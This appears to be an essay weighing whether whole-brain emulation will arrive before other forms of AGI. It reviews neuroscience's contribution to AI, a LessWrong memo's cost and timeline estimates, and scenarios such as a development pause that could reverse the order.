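The argument is plausible if emulation requires a deep understanding of the brain. *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues that uploads, if they ever happen, will come from reverse-engineering the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that builders could copy the brain's parts without understanding how the whole works. If they were right, a team might produce a scan and a running model while learning little that an AI company could use. Even then, the team would have to know the rules by which synapses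 change, which are probably what an AI company would find most useful.

### How much has neuroscience given AI?

The idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, and the layered structure of the visual system inspired the convolutional networks used for images. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) argued that neuroscience remained critically important to AI. The paper reasoned that the space of possible designs for general AI is vast and few of them work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one system known to succeed. It conceded that the two fields now exchanged ideas much less often.

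In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) finds that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. For example, Richard Sutton drew on behavioural psychology and mathematics to develop temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that learns from errors in predicted reward. He published it in 1988, almost a decade before neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a discussion among researchers, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that neuroscience can suggest what to try, but that mathematics and engineering usually provide the "how".

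The 2026 memo from the forum LessWrong that supplied the earlier estimates of GPUs and scanning time also includes a rough tally of 20 major innovations in deep learning. The tally lists neuroscience as a direct cause of two, neural networks and convolutional networks, and as weakly connected to five more. It lists no meaningful connection for any of the seven innovations from 2015 onwards, including the transformer design behind modern language models.

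A tally like this counts a minor improvement in training the same as the idea of a neural network, so it can't measure how much neuroscience has contributed. But the trend is clear enough, and it fits what Hassabis and colleagues said about the two fields becoming less connected. The memo's central estimate is that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

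The next contribution could be large even though the contribution so far has been small. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* also accepts that little has transferred, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress so far. The memo considers a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which averages one year per decade. Its author calls that generous. The one-year average is a guess, but it is more than three times the central estimate, so most of the expected effect could come from a single discovery that probably won't happen.

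Flourish, a company co-founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, hopes to use its own neuroscience laboratory to find AI designs that need less than a tenth of the power of ordinary ones, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In April 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). If Flourish publishes a brain-derived model that matches ordinary ones while using that little power, the case for borrowing designs from the brain will be much stronger. But the company isn't trying to emulate a brain, so even a great success would do little to help predict when anyone will.

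### The case that emulation comes second

The LessWrong memo is the fullest recent argument about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) or whole-brain emulation will come first. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but doesn't expect a human emulation before the mid-2040s. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would follow at least about a year later, based on the memo's timetable for laboratory work.

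The conclusion about order depends almost entirely on the first of these dates. The author cites no survey for it, though it is close to the Metaculus forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a substantial chance that AGI takes longer than 20 years, and the experts' median leaves a 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The argument is much weaker if AGI takes that long. The year of laboratory work matters less to the order, because emulation would still come second even if the work took only a month.

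Another weak point is that the number of measurements needed to find the rules of learning is unknown. The memo's range is ten thousand to ten billion. If the number is near the top of that range, emulation could arrive decades after AGI.

The author wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says the ideas are the author's own and the main text went through extensive human editing. The model wrote most of the appendices, which the author describes as less polished. They contain the GPU calculation, the cost of the experiments and the tally of innovations, so much of the memo relies on its least-checked part. In different places, the memo puts annual spending on relevant neuroscience at $0.5 billion, $1 to $2 billion and $2 to $4 billion. The definitions vary a little, but probably not enough to explain an eightfold difference.

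### What an hour of thought would cost

The memo's central case uses 20,000 GPUs, which cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of human work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The gap with other AI is far larger, since a language model can write a 2,000-word document for less than ten cents, while an emulation that took three hours to write it at human speed would cost $120,000.

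These are today's prices, but emulation is probably decades away, and by then it may cost less than the professional's wage. If computing power per dollar followed the slower trend from the 2008 roadmap, the same emulation would cost about $15 an hour by 2048.

The comparison between emulations and other AI is more robust, because cheaper GPUs would lower the cost of both. The memo estimates that 20,000 GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, or about 200 copies of a future one that needed 100 GPUs. So companies would have little reason to use emulations for ordinary work if they had another kind of human-level AI.

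Compression could change this by reducing the computation an emulation needs. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. About 15 H100s can do that, for $30 an hour at today's prices. Engineers might get closer to that figure by distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. But nobody knows whether distillation would preserve the way a person learns and changes over months, and producing the training data could require running the full emulation for that long. The smaller network might be human-level AI, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduced the causal processes inside the brain.

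### What could reverse the order?

Emulation would come first if other AI turned out to be much harder than most forecasters think. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Robin Hanson expects emulation within a century, but thinks AGI by other routes could take longer. His view of AI looks less likely after recent progress, but would become more plausible if that progress stopped well short of human level.

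Some people want to change the order. The Foresight Institute, which held a workshop on emulation in 2023, says shorter AI timelines led it to ask whether a coordinated effort could speed up emulation enough to reduce the risk from unaligned AI. Schons began his research with a similar motive but is now less certain about it because AI is advancing so fast.

More funding alone would have to produce results very quickly. The memo puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with $100 to $200 billion on AI research, so spending could grow a lot. But the field is tiny, and training more people and building laboratories takes years. If human-level AI arrives by another route in the early 2030s, an emulation programme that began in 2027 would have about five years to do work that even Schons expects to take two decades.

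A pause in other AI development would give emulation more time. Bradley and Saad imagine such a pause in a thought experiment about the ethics of AI. In it, AI systems cause a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s, and governments ban anything more advanced than the leading model of 2030. By 2080, researchers have emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and consider emulation the most promising path to AGI.

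The pause in that story lasts about 40 years, roughly the gap between the Metaculus dates for general AI and for emulation. If Schons's optimistic date is right, a pause of about 15 years might be enough. The terms of the pause would matter as much as its length. A limit on large computing clusters could stop anyone from running a human emulation, and a ban on training new models could slow the tracing of neurons. Governments that feared human-level AI might well ban emulations too.

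A pause that began only after AGI existed could be much shorter, because the AI systems already built could help with the work. The LessWrong memo considers this case. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful for safety and, if they are, a 10 percent chance that governments agree on a moratorium, which makes a 1 percent chance of both. Only the moratorium is needed to change the order, so on the memo's guesses the chance of a reversal could be higher than 1 percent. The moratorium would still have to last as long as the physical work, which takes a year or more.
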